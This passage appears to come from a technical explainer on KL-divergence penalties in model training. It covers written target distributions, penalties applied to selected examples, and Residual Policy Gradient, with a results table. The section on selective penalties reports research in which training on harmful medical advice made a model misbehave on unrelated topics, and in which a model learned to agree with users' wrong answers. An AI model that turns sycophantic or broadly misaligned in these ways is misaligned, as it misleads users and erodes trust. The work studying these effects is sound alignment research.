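Sometimes a developer can describe the target distribution directly, without an expert or a teacher, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that must never swear. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues point out that doing so separates two kinds of failure. The target may describe the wrong behaviour, or training may fail to reach a correct target.

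A written target is especially useful when the overall mix of responses is wrong but no single response is. Suppose 20% of a model's stories have a female main character and a developer wants 50%, with no other change. The target multiplies the probability of each of those stories by 2.5 and that of every other story by 0.625. With a reward of 1 for a female main character and no penalty, the optimum would be 100%. Adding a KL penalty toward the original model gives 50% only at β = 0.72, and that value depends on the original share. MARA also starts from a designed target, in which good answers are equally likely.

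One way for the developer to reach the target is to keep every story with a female main character and a random quarter of the rest, then train on the result. Korbak and colleagues also discuss Generative Distributional Control, which trains a model by minimising the forward KL divergence from a written target. They report that it does about as well as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, because it averages over the target rather than the current policy.

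### Penalties on selected examples

Developers can also apply a KL penalty only to examples of behaviour they want a model to keep. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in supervised training. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. They wanted the model to learn to give the harmful advice without behaving badly elsewhere, as a test case for skills that are useful in one setting and dangerous in others.

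One study trained a model on a medical task and tried to preserve its general behaviour using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Adding these examples to the training data did not help. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty toward the original model, calculated only on these examples, gave one of the best trade-offs among the seven methods tested. Training on pairs of better and worse responses did similarly well.

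A likely reason is that the example responses did not come from the original model. Training on them can teach the model to copy their style, whereas the penalty compares the model's full next-token probabilities with those of the original model. The penalty does not restrict changes on other inputs, so the choice of examples determines which behaviour it preserves.

That protection can be narrow. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model became more likely to agree with wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. On the original kind of arithmetic problem, only examples of correcting users on that same kind of problem prevented this; examples about capital cities did not. The best method removed the part of each update that conflicted with the examples,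 although the KL penalty also looked promising. The results varied widely over six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

### When the starting model is also the target

Regularising toward a starting model can overlap with regularising toward a chosen target. If developers have already trained the starting model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, a penalty for diverging from it protects that behaviour, along with factual errors and unwanted habits of style. Even a model trained only on human writing may contain knowledge and values that a reward model does not capture.

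Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, identify a case in which the starting policy amounts to a record of an earlier goal. In a one-step problem, suppose the starting policy is already optimal for an old reward with an entropy bonus of weight β, so that it is proportional to exp(r_old(a)/β). If training on a new reward uses a KL penalty of the same weight, the target is

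π(a) ∝ exp( (r_old(a) + r_new(a)) / β )

The penalty has added the old reward to the new one, although the training software is never given the old reward. Wang and colleagues show that this also holds for problems with many steps. The same algebra applies to unwanted behaviour in the starting policy. At β = 1, the starting policy in the three-action problem acts like an old reward that was about 4.5 higher for action 3 than for action 1.

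Real starting policies are rarely exactly optimal, so Wang and colleagues also tested a version that separately weighted the two parts of the KL penalty, the starting policy's log-probability and the new policy's entropy. They gave simulated bodies a second task and measured the total reward from the old and new tasks.

| Body | Starting policy | Ordinary KL penalty | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
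| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 |

For Hopper and Ant, training with an ordinary KL penalty lowered the total reward, although in theory it was maximising that total. The differences for Ant are less certain because its results varied by about 1,000 points. With this penalty, the Ant policy's reward on the old task fell from 4,581 to 369, while its reward on the new task rose. The starting policy was a deliberate target in this experiment, but the penalty still did not preserve the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.
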